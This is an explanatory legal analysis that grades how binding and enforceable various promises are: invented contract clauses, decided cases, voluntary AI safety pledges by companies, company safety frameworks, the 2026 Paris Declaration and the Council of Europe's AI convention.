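2. Answer the next five questions for the clause. A clear no on any of them normally means that the clause imposes no duty, so go to step 4. A partly leaves a duty in place, but a lighter or vaguer one.
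3. Answer the question on enforcement under the agreement itself. With a yes, the promise is binding and enforceable. With a partly or a no, it is binding but hard to enforce.
4. Ask whether another law gives someone a claim. If so, the promise is not binding as an agreement but actionable by another route. If not, it is a statement of intent.

"Normally" in the second step allows for exceptions like the UN Charter articles, where states clearly meant to bind themselves in general words. That exception should require strong evidence, because almost any promisor can say afterwards that its vague words were sincere.

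The third result is a wide category. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses a much narrower one. It counts a voluntary code only if following the code creates a formal presumption that a company meets a hard-law duty already in force, so it leaves out an interim code that anticipates future legislation. That makes sense for a map of regulation, but it would be too narrow for a customer misled by a pledge, since a deception statute applies even when the pledge has no link to any other duty.

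### One restriction written five ways

In this invented example, a developer licenses a video analysis model to a city under a signed contract, and the two sides want to address the identification of people from live video.

| Version | Invented wording | Deciding answer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recital | "Whereas the parties share the view that the City should not use the Model to identify people from live video" | No on position | Statement of intent |
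| Aim | "The City aims to avoid using the Model to identify people from live video." | No on mandatory wording | Statement of intent |
| Qualified duty | "The City shall, where appropriate, refrain from using the Model to identify people from live video." | Partly on discretion and enforcement | Binding but hard to enforce |
| Flat prohibition | "The City shall not use the Model to identify people from live video." | Partly on enforcement | Binding but hard to enforce |
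| Prohibition with audit and termination | The flat prohibition, and "The Developer may inspect the City's usage logs on 14 days' notice and may end this agreement if the City breaches this clause." | Yes on all seven | Binding and enforceable |

The recital could still help the developer if the body of the contract allowed only "permitted monitoring" and never defined it. The stated aim could help only if it was false when the city signed. If the city had already ordered cameras for live identification by then, the developer might have a claim for misrepresentation.

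The third and fourth versions get the same result for different reasons. Under "where appropriate", the two sides would argue about what the city promised. The city would say that refraining was not appropriate during a search for a missing child, and it would probably win. Using the model every day against shoplifters would be much harder to defend.

The flat prohibition leaves little to argue about, and a court could order the city to stop violating it. But the city holds the logs, so the developer may never learn of a breach. The developer also loses almost no money when the city identifies a passer-by, which keeps damages low. The people on camera have lost something, but they are not parties to the contract and usually can't sue on it.

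The audit right deals with the first of these problems. The termination right deals with the second, because the developer no longer has to prove a loss or persuade a judge that the breach was serious enough to end the contract. But the last version only permits inspection ("may inspect"), so a developer that wants the city to renew can leave the logs unchecked without breaking any promise.

None of the five versions leads to the third result. The developer could produce it by advertising that no customer uses its model to identify people from live video. If that claim were false and buyers relied on it, a regulator could act under deception law even if the city's contract contained only the recital.

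### A test on six decided cases

The predictions in the next table are based only on each document's wording and type, which are what an outside reader has when a promise is published.

| Case | Prediction | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gabon and Equatorial Guinea, the Bata convention | Binding | Not a treaty |
| Rwanda and the United Kingdom, the notes of 2024 | Statement of intent | Binding |
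| *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining* | Statement of intent | No contractual promise |
| *Sturgeon v Condor* | No duty to compensate for delay | Compensation after three hours |
| *Jet2.com v Blackpool Airport* | Binding and enforceable | Airport liable |
| *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* | Statement of intent | Claim failed |

Three of the six predictions are wrong, but the sample is too small and too weighted towards hard cases to give an error rate. With six easy cases, such as the English paper makers' honour clause, all the predictions would have been right. The correct predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the criteria come partly from these cases. The prediction for *Kleinwort Benson*, for example, was almost certain to be right because the entry on present policy is based on that case.

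The first two misses both happened because evidence from outside the text contradicted the wording. For the Bata convention, that evidence was decades of later conduct, and for the Rwandan notes, it was a record of a call between ministers. Both kinds of evidence belong under legal intent, and a reader who had them would have got both cases right. But the later conduct had not yet happened in 1974, and the record of the call was in government files until the arbitration. A result for a recent text is therefore provisional, and a reader should go back to it as the signatories' conduct accumulates.

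The arbitrators disagreed about Rwanda even with the full file. In a dissenting and separate opinion published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the arbitrator Mohamed Abdel Wahab examined the notes under Article 13 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under that article, an exchange of documents binds states if the documents provide for that effect or if the states otherwise agreed on it. The Rwandan case depended on the second possibility.

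The miss in *Sturgeon* has a different cause, because a recital there helped the judges go beyond the articles. To catch this, the table would have to answer "partly" for almost every recital in EU law, and the criterion would no longer distinguish between them. It seems better to accept the miss and remember that EU judges sometimes extend a rule beyond its text. English courts are much less likely to do that to a contract.

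Judges also disagreed in two of the cases that the table gets right, about mandatory wording in *Kleinwort Benson* and about definiteness in *Jet2.com*. So it helps to note next to each result which single answer, if different, would change it.

### How well readers agree

The procedure is of little use if two careful readers fill in the table differently. Researchers use statistics called kappa and alpha to measure how closely readers agree, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

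People agree well about what kind of rule a sentence contains. In *ComplianceNLP* (2026), three compliance experts sorted sentences from financial rules into obligations, permissions, prohibitions and recommendations, with a kappa of 0.89. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.84 for three people labelling 50 sentences from a university's policies, though with so few sentences the true figure could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.97.

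Language models can do this part well too. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) found that, for every legal term they picked out, models chose correctly between obligation, permission and prohibition. An earlier system labeled 47 out of 49 correctly.

Small models can fail badly on unfamiliar documents. Kaewsawee and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card, labelled 87% of the university's rules correctly. On 200 lease clauses, however, its F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) fell from 0.81 to 0.37. Leases often grant permission with the phrase "Tenant shall be entitled to", and the model read "shall" as imposing a duty on the tenant. Asking who bears the duty catches this mistake, because the tenant gains a right and any duty falls on the landlord.

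Agreement drops when the question needs more judgement. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts read excerpts of technical documentation and rated how well they complied with the EU AI Act. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.65, just under the 0.667 that Krippendorff set as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Without two raters who leaned in opposite directions, it rises to 0.79. For *JUDGEBERT* (2025), annotators judged whether a reworded sentence kept its legal meaning, much as lawyers do when comparing two versions of a safety pledge. The annotators' alpha was 0.10, barely better than chance. One explanation in the paper is that some of them knew the field well enough to supply context that the text left out.

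Zhu got better results on that task by setting the rules in advance. The codebook lists six ways a commitment can change in substance, such as in its scope, its threshold or who must act. Three repeat runs of a Claude model reached an alpha of 0.90 to 0.91 on whether a company had kept, strengthened, weakened or dropped a commitment. Two other Claude models agreed with the final codes at 0.92 on a sample of 50. Their agreement was much lower, about 0.6, on whether the company's own announcement had disclosed the change. No person other than Zhu coded the frameworks independently, so these figures show that models can apply a codebook consistently, but not that they apply it as lawyers would.

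*Prompting from the bench* (2025) is a reason for caution about the second point. It compared models with people on 138 questions about insurance contracts, such as whether ordinary speakers would call something an "accessory", and concluded that large-scale pretraining is not enough to prepare models for such judgements.

None of these raters had to decide whether a whole document was legally binding, and the wording was misleading on that question in two of the six cases. Anyone who needs a reliable answer should have a second person fill in the table without seeing the first person's answers. If one answers yes and the other no, "partly" is usually the safer entry, and both should look for more evidence before continuing.

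## Testing the criteria on pledges by AI companies

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The commitments fail the criterion of legal intent, so they are not contracts. The companies called them voluntary and wrote that they intended them to last until regulations covered much the same ground. No one promised the companies anything in return. The reader can therefore go straight to step 4 of the procedure. Grading the clauses is still useful, because only some are definite enough to support a claim of deception.

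The eight commitments vary a lot in how easily anyone could show that a company had broken them. The companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases" within the scope of the text, and anyone can check whether a report exists. They also committed to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, by both their own staff and outsiders. It is possible to tell whether such testing took place, but the companies set no minimum amount, so a single outside tester working for an afternoon would arguably be enough. At the weak end, they "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to imagine what evidence would prove that a company had failed to do that.

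An easily overlooked scope clause limited the July 2023 White House commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier (Wang, Huang et al., 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). If "current" means July 2023, the clause covers nearly every leading model since. If it means the frontier at the time of each release, the commitments don't cover a model that only matches the best existing one. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model, which is much easier to apply.

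Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 shows how much a missing deadline matters. Google published no safety report with the model and told reporters that it considered the release experimental. A short report followed in April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments from a summit in Seoul, which include a similar promise of public reporting. Google replied that it was honouring them. The parliamentarians had a fair complaint about the spirit of the promise, but neither text set a deadline for reporting.

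### The Seoul promise to stop

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The commitments repeated the eight White House subjects in shorter form and added a promise that each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This is the most definite promise in the pledges discussed here because it names an act and a date. By December 2025, the evaluation group METR had counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them signatories. One of them, xAI, had a draft by the Paris deadline and finished it that August. The eight signatories without a published framework faced criticism at most.

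The promise that attracted the most attention is in the fourth paragraph, where the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot apply safeguards that keep the risks below their thresholds.

The wording is firm and it is clear who must act, but the threshold is a problem. Each company decides for itself what level of risk would be intolerable, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and then assesses its own model against that level. The signatories also wrote that their approaches "may evolve", in which case they would publish updates with reasons. So a company that approaches its threshold can move it, provided it explains why. This is close to the promise in *Strong v. Sheffield*, where a creditor agreed not to ask for his money until he wanted it.

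The sentences around the promise weaken it further. If a model crosses a threshold, the company "intend[s]" to follow processes that allow further development only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The word "commit" applies only "in the extreme", when safeguards "cannot" be applied. A developer whose safeguards are possible but unfinished could argue that its case is not extreme, so only the statement of intention applies.

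A company could still break this promise in a way that any reader could show from its own documents. For example, it could publish a threshold for help with biological weapons, report that its new model meets the threshold, admit that its safeguards do not work, and release the model anyway. But this proof depends on the company publishing evidence against itself, and the signatories allowed themselves to withhold information that is commercially sensitive or would increase risk.

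### The accord of September 2026

The press reported the accord of September 29, 2026 under two names, both of which refer to the same document. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, its title is the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and the signatories describe it in the text as a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The text fills one page, and the signatures are on another.

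Trump also signed a separate executive order that day directing federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Of the two texts, only the order has legal force.

The companies agreed on four layers of controls and audits for firms that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks into other systems.
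2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Press accounts made these steps sound compulsory. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report, quotes the document at some length but summarises it using "mandates" and "must". The signatories wrote that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement because they are unfalsifiable.

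Martin finds one firm verb in the accord, where the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". That promise alone would bind them, even morally, only to hold meetings. But he does not discuss the last sentence that webindia123 quotes, in which the signatories call the controls and audits critical to a safe future and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". "This" can only mean implementing the four layers, so a reader who stopped at "should" would underrate the accord as a public promise.

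By contrast, the signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The accord's closing sentence begins "Regardless of whether this is required of companies". Both passages imply that the steps are not yet law and that the accord does not make them law. The tribunal in the South China Sea arbitration drew a similar inference when it found that governments had signed a declaration while still hoping to negotiate a binding code. The companies also did not promise to support legislation, since "may make sense" leaves each of them free to oppose any particular bill.

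The table grades four promises from the three pledges.

| Criterion | White House 2023: reports on new models | Seoul 2024: stopping if risks stay too high | Accord 2026: four layers | Accord 2026: regular meetings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal intent | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Position in the text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty-bearer | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Mandatory wording | Yes | Yes | Partly: "should", then "are committed" | Yes: "will" |
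| Definiteness | Partly: no deadline | Partly: the company sets the threshold | Partly: no dates | Partly: no interval |
| Discretion left to the promisor | Partly | No | Partly: the company picks its auditor | Partly |
| Enforcement route | No | No | No | No |

The accord gets a "partly" on legal intent because a president and six executives signed it by name, and because "morally binding" was Trump's phrase, not the companies'. A stricter reader could answer no, based on the codification passage. Either answer leads to the same result, because neither of the accord's promises gets a yes on both mandatory wording and definiteness.

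Trump told reporters, "I signed it as president," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The remark identifies the capacity in which he signed, but the four layers are all tasks for companies, not the government.

The duty-bearer criterion is hard to apply to Nvidia, which mainly sells chips but also trains its own models. Whether the four layers concern it depends on whether those models count as frontier models.

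The third layer also raises the question of who counts as an independent auditor. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), written by a professional auditor, calls for rules on the people who would do this work. It argues that a credible market protects the public and keeps careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Auditors gain from rules that keep cheaper competitors out, but without such rules a company could ask a friendly firm one narrow question and report that it had completed the layer.

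All four promises therefore end at step 4. A company that said it was "committed" to outside audits but had no plan to hire an auditor would risk a deception claim. Duball noticed that Trump's list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission. The omission does not reduce the commission's powers, but it suggests that the White House does not expect the commission to police the accord.

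### Company frameworks and the right to revise

A company's own safety framework is longer and more precise than any joint pledge, but the company can rewrite it. The versions compared here date from April 2025 to February 2026.

| Framework | Main promise on dangerous models | How the company can get out of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Models with "High" capability must have sufficient safeguards before release, and "Critical" ones during development too | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model without similar safeguards |
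| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | General release of a model that crosses a critical capability level follows an internal ruling that the safety case is adequate | Security measures are recommendations, and adoption may depend on what other developers do |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Regular public risk reports, with delay of development in narrow circumstances | Its main safety plans are public goals, not firm commitments |

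OpenAI can use its escape clause only if it confirms that the risk landscape really has changed, publicly acknowledges that it is adjusting, and judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. An outsider could at least check for the public acknowledgment, so the clause alone would rate a "partly" for discretion. But OpenAI also has a general power to issue a new framework, which lowers the rating to "no".

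Anthropic's policy change of February 2026 is the clearest example of a company using that power. Since September 2023, Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This was the best-known promise of its kind, and firmer than the Seoul clause that followed. In version 3 of the policy, Anthropic no longer promised to keep this commitment regardless of what its competitors did.

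Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not followed with rules, and the political climate had turned against regulation. No single company could achieve some of the safeguards for the most dangerous models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its rivals raced ahead.

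These reasons are coherent, and the one about tests describes a real defect in any threshold. The one about rivals is harder to accept as a reason for revising. A promise to stop matters mainly when stopping hurts the company and others carry on, and Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. Its best answer is probably that it had expected its policy to lead others to follow, and that this had not worked.

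The new version isn't weaker in every respect. Anthropic now undertakes to publish a risk report every three to six months, a more definite commitment than most of those in the old version. It also says it would delay development if it judged that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Because Anthropic itself judges both conditions, this replacement for the old promise fails the discretion criterion even if the policy is never changed.

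Nobody could have sued to keep the old wording, because it was not part of a contract. To amend the policy, the company needed only its board's approval, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. That is more of a check than most companies accept, but outsiders had no vote on changes.

California's SB 53 had been in force for almost two months by then, but it did not prevent changes to the text, since a developer only has to publish and justify them. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" to meet the California law and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. A reader who wants to know which of Anthropic's statements carry a penalty should therefore start with the compliance framework. Whether the attorney general could also hold the company to the Responsible Scaling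 Policy is untested, although the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could apply to either document.

A revision also applies only from its date onwards. If a company released a model in January in breach of its framework at the time, a new framework in February does not make the January statements true. Saving a dated copy of the framework at each major model release is therefore useful, because companies replace the old file on their websites. Zhu could compare successive versions only because the earlier ones had survived.

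### What companies did about the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to check whether companies kept such pledges. They split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original wording. The reporting commitment, for example, became seven indicators, including whether a company reports its models' limitations and its safety evaluations. They scored all 16 signatories on each indicator, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got the point only if the documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

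The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13% (four indicators). The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group on AI safety, and each scored at least 60%. At least one company got full marks on six of the eight commitments, so most were achievable, at least in principle.

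The commitment to protect model weights had the worst result. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so a thief who copies them has the model. The companies averaged 17%, or eight of a possible 48 points, on three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight points, and the other 11 companies scored zero.

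A score of zero does not prove that a company left its weights unprotected. Only the commitment on reporting included a promise to publish information, and security teams have reasons not to describe their defences. Some of the 11 companies, such as Palantir and Salesforce, make most of their money from software rather than from training frontier models, so the commitment to protect weights was a poor fit for them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both points and recommend that governments write commitments for particular kinds of company.

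The opposite error is also possible. The scores rest entirely on what companies chose to disclose, so a company that writes well about its practices gets credit for them. The researchers excluded leaked documents, press reports and outside analysis to be fair to the companies, which could raise their scores by publishing more. The study therefore measures disclosure at least as much as conduct.

A more basic limitation is that the study cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, since OpenAI or Google might have done the same testing and reporting without them. The Forum's members may have scored high because the pledge pushed them, or because the companies already most active on safety were the first to sign. Wang and colleagues propose that signatories publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment. That would help, particularly if companies also had to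 describe their practices before signing.

The researchers had to construct their own criteria because the commitments gave no way to decide whether a company had done enough. The indicator for trust and safety teams, for example, is whether a company "empowers" them, and two fair-minded scorers could disagree about whether the same company blog post shows this. A court is unlikely to be able to apply such a clause without adding to it, since researchers with months to spend could not.

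No similar study yet covers the September 2026 accord. Its four layers would be easier to score than the 2023 commitments, because whether a company has an outside auditor and a board committee is a yes-or-no question.

### Are voluntary pledges worthless?

Council on Foreign Relations author Martin thinks a pledge like the accord changes nothing important, because it leaves the companies' commercial incentives as they were. A company will move money and computing power to safety only if an extra dollar spent there earns as much as one spent on capability, or if failures become more expensive. He cites Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, which shows an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. A company in that position needs growth, and the accord sets no penalty for putting growth first.

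In his former job, he dealt with agreements that the US government can require companies to sign when a foreign investment threatens national security. By law, these agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. So the government knows how to get binding promises from reluctant companies, but it did not try to do so in September.

Wang and colleagues add that a pledge can do harm, because it may give the public the illusion that a company is acting when it has changed nothing. An accord can also make it easier for legislators to say that somebody is already dealing with the problem. Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal AI legislation, and quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson dismissing earlier proposals from a congressional task force as "rendered obsolete" by the pace of the technology.

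By contrast, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the voluntary route. In Londono (2026), *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, he describes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but notes that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Despite their criticism, Wang and colleagues also see advantages in voluntary measures, which let companies try different ways of meeting a goal, aim at something other than minimising legal risk, and follow the same practice in countries with different laws.

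Londoño's side could argue more forcefully that pledges prepare the way for binding rules. In 2024, for example, the Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks. By the time California's legislators wrote SB 53 in 2025, most of the largest American developers had one, so the legislators could make an existing practice mandatory. Companies also found it harder to call the requirement unworkable when they were already meeting it.

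In this example, legislators wrote the definite parts of the pledges into law, such as publishing a framework and describing outside assessments. They left out the promise to stop developing a dangerous model, and Anthropic dropped its version of that promise within months of the law's passage. Pledges therefore seem to lead to binding rules only to the extent that they are specific enough to be drafted as rules. By that standard, the accord's independent auditor and board committee are more likely to become law than its aim of building public trust.

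Accounting offers a precedent for what might happen next. Until 2002, the American accounting profession largely supervised its own audits, with firms reviewing one another. Then the energy company Enron collapsed after years of false accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. Congress created a public board to inspect auditors and required listed companies to have independent audit committees. Much of this had already been good practice, but it became compulsory only after the scandal. The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 was perhaps a smaller shock of this kind, but at the federal level it led to the accord, not a statute.

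The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) takes a position between the two camps, arguing that the accord can work if it is backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight. That is probably right for audits, since an auditor whom the company hires and can dismiss needs to answer to someone else. It is less clearly right for some other promises. Publishing a framework or a risk report is easy for a company and lets outsiders catch it in a contradiction, so a promise to publish one can be useful with only the ordinary law on false statements behind it. A promise to stop work on a profitable model needs stronger backing. No company has yet publicly had to keep such a promise against its commercial interest, and the company that made the firmest one withdrew it before having to do so.

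## Testing the criteria on government declarations and treaties

On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on the safety of advanced AI, which political leaders, company executives and researchers attended in Paris or by video. Governments and companies jointly signed the resulting declaration. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine heads of state or government (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

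The official copies of the declaration differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, and notes that the statement "remains open to new endorsements". In the Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian copy omits "verification". The omission probably comes from an earlier draft, and the passage creates no duty anyway. But governments that conclude a treaty normally agree on one authentic text and name someone to keep it.

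### Sorting the sentences of the Paris Declaration

The declaration has no articles, but the sentence beginning "To operationalize this shared vision, we commit today" serves the same purpose as "have agreed as follows" in a treaty. The text before it functions as a preamble, describing shared interests and the limits of what any one actor can do. The sentences after it are a mixture of commitments and statements of intent.

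| Type | Wording | What a signatory has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preamble-like | "We reaffirm our shared interest and common responsibility" | Nothing |
| Acknowledgement by governments | "recognize the need" for laws to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage | Nothing, not even propose a law |
| Acknowledgement by everyone | "recognize the value" of better incident reporting, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" | Nothing |
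| Commitment by everyone | "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" | Publish something, after deciding what is sensitive |
| Commitment by governments | "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" for whistleblowers | Set up a channel, by no particular date |
| Commitment by developers | "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks" | Publish information about each model |

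The easiest sentence to misread is the one in which developers "recognize the importance that internal governance must mandate continuous risk management practices". The main verb is "recognize", so the developers have agreed only that such governance is important, even though "must mandate" is the strongest wording in the document. They also commit to "working on" a clear governance structure, which a company could do for years without having one.

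In another sentence, the signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised. This is less demanding than "strict" and "rigorous" suggest, because companies already have to follow standards that the law makes compulsory. The promise adds to those duties only where an authority has recognised a voluntary standard, and each country's authorities decide whether to do that.

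### The shutdown clause and the evaluator clause

In the declaration, "developers of frontier models" promise to "implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", including for models in training or in use only inside the company. In an adjacent promise, they commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

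The shutdown clause is one of the firmest that companies have signed at a government event. It isn't qualified by "as appropriate", and an engineer could check in an afternoon whether a company can halt a training run. It also covers models that the public never sees, which matters because at least one of the models in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was unreleased.

The commitment still has gaps. "Within their control" leaves out copies of a model that other people have downloaded, and several signatories publish models for download. The companies promised to have a mechanism, but they did not promise to use it at any particular point. The examples in brackets are "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns", so a company might argue that limiting what a model can access is enough.

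The evaluator clause leaves almost everything to the company. The qualifier "consistent with existing practices" weakens it most, because a company that has never let outsiders test its models could say that its existing practice is not to. The declaration does make an unqualified promise of "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" earlier, in the sentence about national standards. A company would answer that the later clause deals specifically with developers and evaluators, and that a specific clause normally prevails over a general one. That is the better reading, so the earlier promise probably doesn't override the later clause's qualifiers.

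CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared risk limits. It is weaker on limits than the 2024 Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to set their own thresholds.

### What law could govern a text signed by states and companies?

The declaration contains no clause on its legal force, governing law, disputes or withdrawal. Three bodies of law could in theory apply to it.

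Treaty law does not cover promises to or from the companies. The International Court of Justice considered a similar mix of government and company commitments in 1952, after Iran nationalised its oil industry. Iran had granted a concession to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1933, following a dispute that Britain had taken to the League of Nations. Britain argued that the concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty between the two governments. The Court held that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign corporation.

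The Paris text differs in that several governments signed it, so they could have used it to make a treaty among themselves. Heads of state and government have the authority to do that by signature. But nothing suggests they meant to. The Dutch government published the text as a "diplomatic statement", and the French presidency filed it under press releases. The whistleblower promise is the most specific one governments made, and someone might argue that it binds each of them as a unilateral declaration. The 1986 ruling on Mali's president counts against this, since these governments could easily have signed a binding agreement instead.

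National contract law is another possible source of obligation. States do make contracts with companies, and they include choice-of-law and arbitration clauses when they want the contract to survive a change in local law. Without a chosen law, a judge would usually apply the law of the country most closely connected with the agreement, and France is the obvious choice here. Unlike English law, French law does not require each side to give something in return, but it does require that the parties intended to create obligations and that the content of the agreement is certain. The shutdown clause might be certain enough, but there is little evidence that the parties intended to create obligations.

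That leaves consumer protection law, and the European version fits this kind of text well. Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, breaking a commitment in a code of conduct can count as misleading consumers. The commitment must be "not aspirational but … firm" and verifiable, and the company must have told customers that it is bound by the code. Those conditions are nearly the same as two of the seven criteria. The shutdown clause could meet them if a company advertised its signature, but the evaluator clause could not. No court has decided whether a declaration like this counts as a code of conduct, and a consumer authority would also have to show that the promise could affect what customers buy.

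### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened for signature a Framework Convention on AI, which is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). It describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind (Council of Europe, 2026).

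The label is right about the type of instrument, but the convention does not bind anyone yet. It enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on May 15. Four more ratifications are needed, and at least three must come from member states because the EU is not one.

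Canada, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom have signed both this convention and the Paris Declaration. None has ratified the convention, so none has yet accepted a legal duty under either text. However, a general rule forbids a state that has signed a treaty from defeating its purpose before deciding whether to ratify it.

Most of the convention's duties begin "Each Party shall adopt or maintain measures". "Shall" is mandatory and it is clear who must act, but "or maintain" means that a government satisfied with its existing laws may not have to do anything new. Qualifiers loosen many articles further. Governments must take measures to promote reliability "as appropriate" (Article 12) and require testing before first use "where appropriate" (Article 16). Under Article 13, each party "is called upon" to enable supervised test environments, which is hortatory wording even though it appears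 in a treaty.

A few of the convention's duties are specific. Article 24 requires a government to report, within two years of becoming a party, on what it has done. Article 26 requires at least one independent oversight body with the powers and resources to do its job. The table shows grades for two of the convention's clauses, as they would stand once it is in force, beside the two from Paris.

| Criterion | Paris: shutdown mechanisms | Paris: outside evaluators | Convention, Article 24: report within two years | Convention, Article 16(4): assess the need for a ban |
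| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal intent | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Position in the text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty-bearer | Partly: "frontier" undefined | Partly: "frontier" undefined | Yes | Yes |
| Mandatory wording | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Definiteness | Partly: no date or trigger | No: "support" | Yes | Partly: no date |
| Discretion left to the promisor | Partly | No | Yes | Partly: "where it considers" |
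| Enforcement route | No | No | Partly | Partly |

Article 16(4) requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI call for "a moratorium or ban" or some other measure, where it considers those uses incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is binding, but it only requires an assessment. A government that considers a ban and decides against it has complied, and a government that sees no incompatibility does not have to make the assessment.

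Once in force, the convention would be binding but hard for states to enforce against each other. Under Article 29, governments in a dispute "shall seek a settlement" by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so no party can be taken to court without its consent. A party can also withdraw at any time, effective three to four months after it gives notice.

The scope of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence matters as much as the wording of its obligations. It excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of what worries people about frontier models happens before release.

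### The choice on private companies

The negotiators disagreed over how far a human rights treaty should apply to companies, so they gave each party a choice. Every party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For all other private activity, each party "shall address risks and impacts" and must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's main principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

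Norway declared that it would apply the principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine declared that it would take other appropriate measures but did not name any. The EU will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act, so ratification adds little to what companies in the EU already have to do. A government can also change its declaration at any time.

Norway and Ukraine signed the same convention but made different promises about companies. No company can breach the convention, because the duty always falls on the state.

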